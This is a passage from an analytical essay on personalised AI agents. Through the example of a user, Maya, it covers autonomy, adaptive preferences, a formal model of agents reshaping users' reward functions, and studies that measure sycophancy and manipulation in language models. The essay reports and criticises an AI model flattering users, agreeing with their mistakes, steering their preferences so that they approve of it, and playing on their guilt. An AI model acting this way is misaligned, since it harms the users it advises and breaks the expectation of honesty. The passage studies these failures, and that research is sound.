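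Maya can't carry out this test by herself, because only the company has the record. The company could show it to her and ask, but she would be judging the agent's influence after it had been influencing her for two months. Defenders of historical accounts therefore require that the reflection itself be free of distortion. Somebody then has to decide which influences distort, which reopens the disagreement about autonomy.

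### Relationships and power

Some philosophers think that even a thorough examination of Maya's own attitudes can't establish whether she is autonomous. A well-known case is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. She has no inner conflict about this. On Frankfurt's account she seems autonomous, and many feminist philosophers find that hard to accept.

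Relational accounts give social relationships a larger role in autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides them into causal and constitutive accounts. On a causal account, relationships help or hinder a person in developing the abilities she needs to govern herself. Maya's autonomy then depends on whether her evenings with the agent make her better or worse at reaching her own conclusions about money.

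Constitutive accounts treat certain social conditions as part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person must have real power over the choices that shape her life. The company can change the agent overnight and keeps a record that Maya can't see, so it has some power over her. But she can delete the application, and she has lost far less power than the people in Oshana's examples, such as slaves.

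Andrea Westlund argues that people can hold a commitment autonomously, even one to their own subordination, if they are answerable to others for it. Her account would therefore give more weight to how Maya responds to her sister. The commitment may be Maya's own, despite its origin, if she can explain why she no longer buys anything for herself and takes her sister's objections seriously, but it probably isn't if she can only repeat what the agent has told her.

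Uma Narayan sets a much lower standard. She would treat any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person had a serious cognitive or emotional impairment or was coerced. Maya easily meets this standard. Narayan wants to limit state interference in people's lives, and her standard is sensible for deciding whether a government may stop Maya from using the agent, but it is less useful for deciding whether the company may cite Maya's new preferences to defend itself.

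### The fox and the grapes

An agent can change what a user wants without trying to persuade them, because people adjust their preferences to what they get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and stops wanting them. He distinguished them from preferences that change through learning, since the fox has discovered nothing about the grapes. The fox's preference changes unconsciously, which spares him the discomfort of wanting something he can't have.

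Suppose Maya used to enjoy arguing with friends about her plans. Her friends keep cancelling, and the agent agrees with whatever she proposes. After two months she says she would rather not have her plans questioned. She may have learned that the arguments made her anxious and did no good, or she may have stopped wanting what she could no longer get. One rough way to find out is to give her some good-natured criticism again and see whether she enjoys it.

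In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Serene Khader warns against concluding that nobody needs to respect an adaptive preference. She points out that we defer to people's choices because we regard the choices as their own, so declaring a choice non-autonomous gives others a reason to overrule it. Her example is a teenage girl who leaves school to marry because marriage offers some security and girls who finish school can't find decent jobs. Outsiders who assume that the girl doesn't know her own mind have little reason to ask why she left, and they may take away the best option she has.

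Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, directs the same objection at accounts like Oshana's. If autonomy requires good social conditions, then oppressed people lack it by definition and become legitimate targets of paternalism. In earlier work she had kept the term "adaptive preference" but separated it from autonomy. She defined it as a preference that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and that we believe the person might be persuaded to change if they examined it and had better conditions.

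The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* objects that she draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from the bad effects of telling people they lack it. The criticism is fair, because a claim can be true even if people would misuse it, but her warning about the misuse still stands.

Maya's situation is nothing like that of the women Khader writes about, but part of the warning applies to her. She may prefer the agent's company because she works shifts and her friends don't. If her sister deleted the application on the grounds that the preference wasn't really Maya's, she would be treating Maya like a child. The preference can be a good reason for her sister to leave her alone. But it is a poor defence for the company, which helped to shape it, just as an employer who has taught his staff to expect no holidays can't defend himself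 by saying that they never ask for any.

### When the changed user approves

The company's defence is circular if it relies on preferences that its agent has changed. The agent adapts to Maya, Maya changes in response, and she then approves of the adaptation. She might approve because the agent has helped her, or because it has made her easier to please, so her approval alone can't show whether the change was good. The circularity doesn't show that the change was bad either, since a pupil who comes to love Bach will also approve of the teacher who changed his taste.

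Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. Designers often describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible situations, possible actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. The rewards normally follow a fixed rule. Carroll and colleagues let them depend on the person's state of mind, written $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ then affects both the next situation and the next state of mind:

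$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The same reply can now have one value for Maya today and another for Maya as she was in the spring. Before anybody can say which behaviour is best over $H$ periods, they have to decide whose values to add up. Let $v(x_t,\theta)$ be how much a person in state of mind $\theta$ values $x_t$, the events of period $t$. Two of the possible totals are

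$$U_{\text{each moment}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} v(x_t,\theta_t), \qquad U_{\text{original}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} v(x_t,\theta_1)$$

The formulas differ only in the subscript of $\theta$. The left-hand sum uses Maya's preferences at the time to evaluate each period, and the right-hand sum uses her initial preferences throughout.

### Two periods of challenge or agreement

Suppose that in each of two periods the agent can either challenge Maya's plans or agree with them. At first, a period of challenge is worth 6 to her and a period of agreement is worth 4. A period of agreement changes her values, so that afterwards challenge is worth 3 to her and agreement is worth 9. A period of challenge doesn't change her values.

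Constant agreement scores 4 + 9 = 13 and constant challenge scores 6 + 6 = 12 when each period is valued by the preferences she has at the time. When both periods are valued by her original preferences, constant agreement scores 4 + 4 = 8 and constant challenge still scores 12. The table adds the mixed plans and a third standard, which values both periods by her final preferences.

| What the agent does | Preferences at each moment | Original preferences | Final preferences |
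|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges, then challenges | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Challenges, then agrees | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Agrees, then challenges | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Agrees, then agrees | 13 | 8 | 18 |

An agent that maximised Maya's total satisfaction, judged in each period by her preferences at the time, would therefore agree with her from the start, even though she would rather be challenged. The gain in the second period outweighs the loss in the first. The incentive grows with the number of periods. Over ten periods, constant agreement scores 85 and constant challenge scores 60. Judging every period by her final preferences favours agreement even more. Carroll and colleagues compare this last standard to the usual training on human feedback, in which people judge a reply after reading it.

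An agent that considered only the next period would choose challenge, because 6 is more than 4, and Maya would never change. But making an agent short-sighted doesn't always help. A short-sighted recommendation system will serve clickbait to get the next click, while one that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait because it loses the user's trust.

Following Maya's original preferences looks safe in this example only because she started out valuing challenge. If she had signed up in a bad month, with values of 3 and 9, an agent following her original preferences would have kept agreeing with her after she recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

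*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a similar danger in assistants that keep learning. The simulated assistant updates its picture of the user gradually, so the picture lags behind her, and the assistant's influence pulls her back towards it. If Maya has moved from 0 to 10 on some scale while the picture is still at 0, and the pull is a fifth of the gap, she slips back to 8. The paper assumes this pull and doesn't measure it in real users. Its simulations show what would happen to people's values if the pull exists. For example, a user and her assistant can stay in close agreement while both diverge from the world around them.

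We also can't tell from the scores which standard is right. Suppose "challenge" were renamed "harshness" and "agreement" were renamed "kindness", and Maya was at first too hard on herself to enjoy kindness. The same scores would then describe a recovery, and most people would side with the changed Maya. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, changing the story but not the mathematics can reverse one's judgement.

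### Asking Maya which preferences should count

The company might ask Maya which standard to use. Before the first period, she would have reason to choose her original preferences, since she doesn't want the agent to talk her out of them. After a period of agreement, she would have reason to choose her current ones. Her answer is itself a preference she has at a particular time, so the company would largely determine it by choosing when to ask.

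A user might tell the agent at the outset, "Go by whatever I want at the time." This would be an original preference for following her later ones, and it would carry some weight. It would carry much more if she knew that the agent could affect what she later wants. People who give a friend the same instruction usually assume that the friend won't be influencing what they want in the meantime.

One compromise is to combine the standards. Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. If Maya's original preferences have a weight of $w$ and her changed ones $1-w$, constant challenge scores $12w + 6(1-w)$ and constant agreement scores $8w + 18(1-w)$. Challenge therefore scores higher only if $w$ is more than three quarters. Maya could choose the weight, but she would probably choose a higher $w$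 before her preferences change than after.

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids weights. The agent may follow a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no agent, in every state of mind she might have. Suppose Maya values a period without the agent at 5 in either state of mind, so two periods are worth 10. Constant challenge fails because it is worth only 6 by her changed preferences, and constant agreement fails because it is worth only 8 by her original ones. One period of each passes, with scores of 10 and 12. But if a period without the agent is worth 6, every plan fails except leaving the agent switched off. The rule can also reject a plan because of Maya's changed preferences even if, under that plan, the agent never agrees with her and so never causes the change.

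Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that following this rule would often mean doing nothing. They would let systems influence people within limits, one of which is that the person, judging by her final preferences, should endorse the whole course of events. This limit permits both of the extreme plans, because Maya ends up content with her original preferences after constant challenge and content with her changed preferences after constant agreement. It counts against the mixed plans, since she ends up wishing they had contained more agreement. Any distinction between the two extreme plans would have to come from the other limits Kanwal and Tran want, which include protection against manipulation. They haven't tested the proposal.

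Judging the agent by what Maya would have come to want without it avoids the circularity, because the agent can't influence that. But nobody can observe what she would have wanted, although trials that assign people to different versions of an agent can estimate this for groups. The standard would also count against a good tutor, whose purpose is partly to give pupils interests they wouldn't have developed otherwise.

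So the third premise is plausible for the answers Maya gave on the form, at least with regard to the agent's influence. For her later answers, the company would need evidence of how its agent had affected them, which it wouldn't get by asking her again whether she is happy.

### Tying oneself to the mast

Maya could try to settle the matter in advance by telling the agent to keep challenging her even if she later asks it to stop. Philosophers and doctors call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without going to them, and orders them to ignore his pleas for release. Some psychiatric patients use such contracts to agree, while they are well, to treatment they expect to refuse during their next episode.

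Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant must either overrule an adult's decision about what she eats or let her first request have no effect.

Ulysses was in a better position than Alice or Maya. He knew what the Sirens would do to him and could expect to be grateful once the ship had passed them. Maya can't foresee the effect of two months of conversation as clearly, and it may never wear off. She may also have good reasons for her new request. If she loses her job, she may want a few weeks of comfort, and it would be cruel for the agent to hold her to her old instructions.

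How much the earlier request counts should therefore depend on what caused the later one. If the agent's habit of agreeing has made Maya dislike being challenged, the earlier request deserves a good deal of weight, because this is what she was guarding against. If something else has changed her mind, the earlier request deserves much less weight. The agent has only her messages to go on, so it will often be unable to tell which of these happened.

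Binding Maya completely would also conflict with her right to withdraw consent. If she told the agent to stop challenging her during a midnight argument about headphones, it could remind her why she asked to be challenged, wait until the next day, and then do as she says.

Maya's request for encouragement to save is a mild Ulysses contract, because she made it knowing she would later be tempted to spend. The company could abuse it. If Maya complained that the reminders about her mother upset her, the agent might treat the complaint as the weakness she had asked it to help her resist. But she asked for help with her spending, and she can object to the agent's methods without wanting to spend. The agent should stop mentioning her mother at once, and it can still tell her that a 60-euro pair would do.

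## The gap between what users approve of and what serves them

The fourth premise of the argument from asking is that acting on Maya's preferences does not work against her interests. Her request for encouragement to save seems to satisfy it, since most people are better off with an emergency fund. But suppose she shows the agent a letter threatening to stop paying her landlord rent until he mends the boiler, and asks whether it's any good. She would like to hear that it is. If withholding rent could get her evicted, praising the letter would earn her highest rating but also do her the most harm.

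### Getting what one wants and being better off

Many economists and some philosophers have held that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants. Derek Parfit described a problem for this view in 1984. A man meets a stranger with a disease that seems fatal, feels sorry for her and strongly wants her to recover. She recovers years later, after he has forgotten her. He gets what he wanted, but it makes no difference to his life.

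Preferences can also rest on mistakes, as Maya's wish to send the letter may do. Informed-preference theories therefore base a person's good on what she would prefer if she were informed, instead of what she actually prefers. Peter Railton's version asks what a fully informed Maya would want the actual Maya to want. The extra step matters because the actual Maya can use a review of headphones that a fully informed Maya would not need. Critics reply that a fully informed Maya might be so different from the actual Maya that her wishes would have no authority over the actual Maya's life.

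Daniel Hausman argues that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them, not what defines it. He considers this evidence strong only when people are trying to benefit themselves, know enough and are good judges of the matter. Maya meets these conditions when she chooses between bullet points and paragraphs. She doesn't meet them when she asks about the letter, because she doesn't know enough about tenancy law.

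### The charge of paternalism

A defender of personalisation can object that it is paternalistic to judge Maya's requests by her interests. If she wants an agent that takes her side and a company gives her one that criticises her, the company has decided that it knows better. Seana Shiffrin has argued that it is paternalistic to take over a matter that is properly someone else's to decide, on the grounds that one's own judgement is better, even if this does not restrict anyone's freedom. By this standard, an agent that withheld comfort because comfort was bad for Maya would be paternalistic, even though she could close the application at any time.

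Paternalism is a strong objection to some remedies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for a user's risks disempowering her, even with good intentions. But if the agent tells Maya that her letter could get her evicted, she still decides whether to send it, and the warning is no more paternalistic than the same warning from a lawyer.

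The objection also can't support the fourth premise. Maya may have a right to a flattering agent, just as she has a right to smoke, but that doesn't make either one good for her. A company that appeals to her right to choose is relying on her consent and autonomy, and it can't then present the same choice as proof that she benefits.

### People prefer agents that share their opinions

The distinction between preference and interest matters in practice when users give their highest ratings to agents that don't serve them best. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that they do. In the study, 1,000 people in the United Kingdom spent three to five minutes discussing a controversial subject, such as higher taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research, with an agent. The researchers measured each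 person's opinion and extroversion beforehand, then randomly assigned the agent to argue for or against the motion and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

People found an agent that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. The correlation between agreement and trust was modest, at 0.29 for the agent arguing in favour and 0.24 for the one arguing against. But the same model argued both sides, so people's ratings of its competence varied with whether it agreed with them.

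Matching the agent's personality to the user's did little. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted agent about equally, and introverts trusted the introverted agent less than extroverts did. The researchers suggest that introverts may find it tiring to carry a conversation with a reserved partner. They tested only extroversion, so matching some other trait might matter more.

People's opinions changed more after they talked to an agent that disagreed with them, even though they rated such agents as less persuasive. Part of the difference may be a statistical effect, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Still, the ratings were a poor guide to which agent had influenced them.

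### How information about a user becomes agreement

Sycophancy is an agent's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Personalisation can encourage it in two ways. One is through training on a person's own ratings. Suppose a scoring program gives Maya's replies marks for accuracy and for agreement, and multiplies each mark by a weight. An honest reply about her letter gets 4 for accuracy and 1 for agreement, and a flattering reply gets 2 and 4. For a typical user, with weights of 1 and 0.5, the scores are

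$$r(\text{honest}) = 1\times 4 + 0.5\times 1 = 4.5, \qquad r(\text{flattering}) = 1\times 2 + 0.5\times 4 = 4$$

so the system prefers the honest reply. Maya has been choosing the friendlier of two replies for weeks, and this has raised her weight on agreement to 1. The scores become

$$r_{\text{Maya}}(\text{honest}) = 4 + 1 = 5, \qquad r_{\text{Maya}}(\text{flattering}) = 2 + 4 = 6$$

and the system now prefers the flattering one. By the formula that turns a gap in scores into a probability, the chance that she would pick the flattering reply has risen from 38% to 73%. The prediction may be perfectly correct. The trouble is that she made her earlier choices about recipes and birthday messages, where agreeing with her cost nothing.

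The other way needs no training on Maya's ratings. If the prompt contains a note that she prides herself on standing up to landlords, the note strongly suggests which reply she hopes for, and an instruction to personalise may make the model more likely to give it. Condensing earlier chats into such notes seems to add to the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found that models were more sycophantic when they worked from extracted memories than when they received the earlier chats themselves. A likely reason is that a short note keeps Maya's opinion but omits the doubts she expressed with it.

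### Tests with real and invented users

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models, together with ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person was in the wrong.

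The table shows how often each model gave a sycophantic reply when it had no information about the user, and how many percentage points that rate rose when it had some.

| Model | No user information | Full chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
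| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

In three of the models, a short profile drawn from the chats had a much larger effect than the chats themselves. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain some of the difference. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no clear effect, so giving a model information about its user doesn't seem to make the problem unavoidable.

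Students in the same study judged how closely explanations of political subjects from two of the models matched their own views. Adding the chat history made no difference on average. The match improved by up to half a point on a four-point scale, but only where the model could infer the student's politics.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a larger test, called PRISK, in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave 13 models about 3,000 questions that didn't require knowing who was asking, and added a user profile, memories of earlier chats, both or neither. On a scale where 100 means no sycophancy, the average score fell from 87 with neither to 25 with both. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the replies they examined switched to the opposite side.

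PRISK also measured a harm that users would find hard to notice. For open-ended requests for advice, the researchers listed the options that would be useful to each invented user. The models mentioned 81% of these on average without personal information, but only 40% when given a profile and memories. Which options they left out depended partly on the user's gender, age and health. Users who never see a useful option are unlikely to give the response a thumbs-down for leaving it out.

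As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had models consider whether the personal information was relevant before replying. This greatly reduced pointless references to the user's life but did less to reduce sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding such references rose from 21.5 to 81, while its score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 0.4 to only 21, compared with 55 when it had no user information. A reply can therefore be sycophantic without mentioning any personal information.

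### Tracing agreement back to its sources

Many sycophancy tests count agreement as a fault even when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted it as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the particular user, not just to the presence of a profile.

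The same researchers looked for the source of this tendency in three collections of human ratings that developers use for training. People preferred the more agreeable reply, but often only slightly. In the collection with the largest gap, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In many cases the user was right, so agreement was appropriate.

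The collections differed most on mistaken moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they like, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which paid people in five countries to compare replies and was designed to study diverse values, it had a disadvantage of 2.3 points. So raters don't always favour flattery, and part of the difference may come from what they think they are supposed to judge.

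### Advice and debate

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personal information can make a model more willing to challenge a user. They gave nine models invented descriptions of users, with traits such as age, education and personality, and compared the replies with ones written without a description. A language model judged which reply in each pair showed more of a given quality. If the description made no difference, the judge would pick the personalised reply 50% of the time.

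When users asked for personal advice, the personalised reply was more sympathetic in 65.8% of pairs and more tentative in 70%, but more accepting of the user's account of the problem in only 26.8%. For instance, an agent personalised to Maya, who was anxious and conscientious, might ask whether the letter was really about the boiler or about feeling ignored.

In debates, the effect was reversed. After a user said "I strongly disagree with your argument", the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 72.6% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl think that models learn to use information about a person differently depending on their role, to diagnose the problem when acting as an adviser and to avoid conflict when acting as a peer.

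They also tested a conflict much like Maya's, between a long-term goal and an immediate preference. One language model played a user with a goal such as getting fit without injury, and argued for ten rounds for something that would undermine it. The advising model increasingly gave in. A description of the user didn't speed this up, but arguments based on the user's supposed experiences did. Some of this yielding might be reasonable, since a user's experiences can affect what she should do. If Maya explains that she can't concentrate in a noisy office, the headphones become a better purchase, and an agent that ignored this would give worse advice.

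### Why the measurements differ

The effects range from nothing to more than 60 points, mainly because the researchers counted different things. PRISK's score falls whenever a personalised reply leans further towards the user's preferences than a general one does. If Maya's profile records that she likes the countryside, and a comparison of city and country living then leans towards the country, the score falls, although she might find the reply more useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would count the reply only if it endorsed a claim that deserved correction. Their average of 7 points is therefore the better estimate of harmful agreement, and PRISK's 62-point drop is better read as showing how strongly profiles influence replies.

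Two of the studies used conflicts from the same Reddit forum but got different results. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made three models much less likely to find fault with the user, while Kelley and Riedl found no change in how models assigned blame. The profiles probably explain the difference. Jain and colleagues drew theirs from weeks of real conversation and told the models to personalise. Kelley and Riedl gave no such instruction and combined traits at random, so their profiles contained few clues about what somebody wants to hear.

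The studies' results also differ for long text unrelated to the user. It raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models Jain and colleagues tested, but slightly lowered it in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. One study used general conversations and the other used mathematics, science and coding texts, and most of the models were different too.

In all four studies, language models did most of the judging, and nobody followed the advice in real life. The models tested are also older than the best ones available in late 2026, and their susceptibility varied so much that the figures can't be applied to a new product. A company that wants to rely on the fourth premise would have to test its own agent with its own memory system.

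### What flattering advice does to people

Sycophancy would matter less if users discounted it, as people discount a salesman's compliments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with an agent over eight rounds of conversation. Half had an agent that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and half had one that didn't.

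On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic agent rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The researchers didn't know who had been at fault, but they had assigned people at random, so the two groups should have been equally blameworthy on average, and the agent caused the difference in how they saw themselves. Another 804 people read about an invented conflict and imagined being the person asking, and the effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

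In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the agent more and were more willing to use it again. They may have missed the problem partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. Maya can't easily tell that a reply has neglected her landlord's point of view if she has neglected it too. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and reach the same conclusion.

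The experiments measured intentions, which may not match what people later do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that followed people for three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users of sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice of response styles, most people chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood rather than because its advice was better.

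Some people seem to benefit from validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what users write about ChatGPT's sycophancy, includes accounts of people whose mental health improved after they received validation from it. Others lost confidence in their own work when they realised the praise had been automatic. Such posts can't show how common either experience is, but they make it unlikely that the same amount of reassurance is right for everyone.

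### Approval in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, using software that let them study patterns without reading individual chats. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

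The researchers could rarely tell a person's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. An agent that agrees with a user that her family is spying on her creates a potential for distorted beliefs. If a user keeps asking the agent whether her partner is a bad person, she may be letting it make her moral judgements for her, and if she sends the break-up message it wrote unchanged, the action may not be her own. A language model graded each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

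Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

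Approval also depended on whether users realised that something had gone wrong. It was above average where the transcript showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief, since users who still believe something false have no reason to mark the conversation down. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values, often because they regretted what they had done. Some told the agent "it wasn't me" after sending a message it had written.

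These figures don't prove that users prefer being disempowered. People choose which conversations to rate, they rate a whole conversation rather than one reply, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more independent answer. Sharma and colleagues add that the approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". We should take this possibility seriously because deferring is often sensible. Patients defer to doctors, and Maya might reasonably tell the agent to pick any decent pair of headphones under 60 euros so she can stop thinking about it.

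If users really do wish to defer to the agent, they aren't merely confused about what they want. But whether deferring serves them depends on whether the agent deserves their trust. Maya loses little by deferring about which headphones to buy, because she will soon hear whether they are any good. If she defers about whether to forgive her sister and the agent is wrong, she may never find out.

### When approval is good evidence

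Users' approval is most informative when they can soon see for themselves whether they got what they needed, so it is good evidence about some of the things they ask of an agent and poor evidence about others.

| What the user asks for | What her approval shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A format, such as lists or no emojis | She finds the replies easy to use | Very little |
| Shorter or longer replies | The length suits her time and attention | A warning that a short reply left out |
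| Agreement | She liked the answer | Whether she was right |
| Reassurance | She felt better afterwards | Whether she had cause to worry |
| Companionship | She enjoyed the conversation | Its effect on her over weeks or months |

Users' approval is most reliable as a guide to what serves them when it concerns format. Maya is the best judge of whether she can read a reply comfortably, and a good format requires little else. Approval is nearly as reliable for length when the question is an everyday one. But if a short answer about her letter omits the risk of eviction and she doesn't already know about it, she won't notice the omission, and her approval will show only that the answer was short enough.

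A user may enjoy an agent's agreement even when it is harming her, so her approval is not good evidence that it serves her. The same is true of reassurance, unless its only purpose is to make her feel better. For example, if she can't sleep the night before her grandmother's funeral and wants to hear that her speech will be fine, her relief is good evidence that the reply helped. But relief at hearing that a lump is nothing to worry about is no evidence that the reply helped her.

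People enjoy an agent's companionship immediately, but any harm from it appears later. In the four-week trials by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to the friendlier chatbots without any discernible gain in well-being. A better way to find out whether the agent's company is good for Maya would be to ask her after a month how she is getting on with her friends, and compare her answers with those of similar people who had a less companionable agent.

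Maya's request for a warm tone is harder to classify, because warmth can be a matter of format or of agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking schemes for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". A small model trained on it agreed inappropriately about 6 percentage points more often than one trained on a scheme that rewarded the opposite quality. Maya's company can't tell from her thumbs-up which kind of warmth she is getting. It could find out by having a housing lawyer read warm and neutral replies to letters like hers and count how many of each mention the risk of losing the flat.

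## What manipulation is and whether consent removes it

Suppose the company runs its tests and finds that reminders like Maya's leave people with more savings and few regrets. Her sister could accept this, and agree that Maya needs an emergency fund, but still object that the agent's remark about their mother got Maya to save by playing on her guilt. The company would answer with the fifth premise of the argument from asking, that influence Maya has consented to does not manipulate her.

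One simple definition of manipulation is wrongful influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most philosophers prefer to leave out "wrongful" so that they can identify manipulation before asking whether it is wrong. The fifth premise is about wrongful manipulation, so consent could support it in two ways. Maya's consent might mean that the agent's method is no longer manipulative. Or the method might still be manipulative but no longer wrong, just as a punch isn't an assault when both people have agreed to box.

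### Persuasion, nudging and coercion

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and lets her weigh them. The agent persuades Maya when it points out that a 60-euro pair of headphones would meet her needs and that the price difference would cover a week of her savings plan. Coercion uses a threat that a person can't reasonably be expected to resist. The agent would coerce Maya if it threatened to send her chats to her employer unless she closed the shop's page.

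Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the word "nudge" for a subtle influence that steers people towards better choices without forcing them. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting fruit at eye level, and a surgeon nudges a patient by saying that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. The agent would nudge Maya if it displayed her savings balance next to every price.

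Philosophers disagree about whether nudges manipulate. Defenders point out that some steering is unavoidable, since the surgeon has to mention one of the two figures first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. An agent also has to mention some things before others, but that doesn't justify choosing whichever order makes Maya feel worst.

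Flattery, nagging and guilt trips are neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and people commonly call them manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what these tactics have in common.

### Influence that stays hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The person being influenced isn't aware of it, and couldn't easily discover it if she tried to work out what was affecting her decision. This definition separates manipulation from coercion, because a threat works only if the victim knows about it. It also helps explain why people worry about online influence, which is often hard to notice.

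But some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, discusses an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. In another of Klenk's examples, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

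Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on such examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops manipulating her once she sees through him, even though his behaviour hasn't changed. The definition also encourages people to blame the victim, since a company could respond to complaints by telling its users to be more alert. Its defenders could require only an attempt to hide the influence, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum explicitly require the attempt to succeed. The weaker requirement also wouldn't cover Janice's father, who hides nothing.

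Maya can see the remark about her mother, but not the record of what works on her or the fact that the application used that record to choose the remark. The influence is therefore hidden only if it includes the choice of remark. It seems right to include that choice, because she would probably react differently if she knew how it was made.

### Influence that bypasses reason

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as people imagine, by making them buy a drink with a message too brief to notice. But a definition this strict misses ordinary guilt trips. Janice thinks about her parents' fear and decides to stay at home, so her father has influenced her reasoning without bypassing it.

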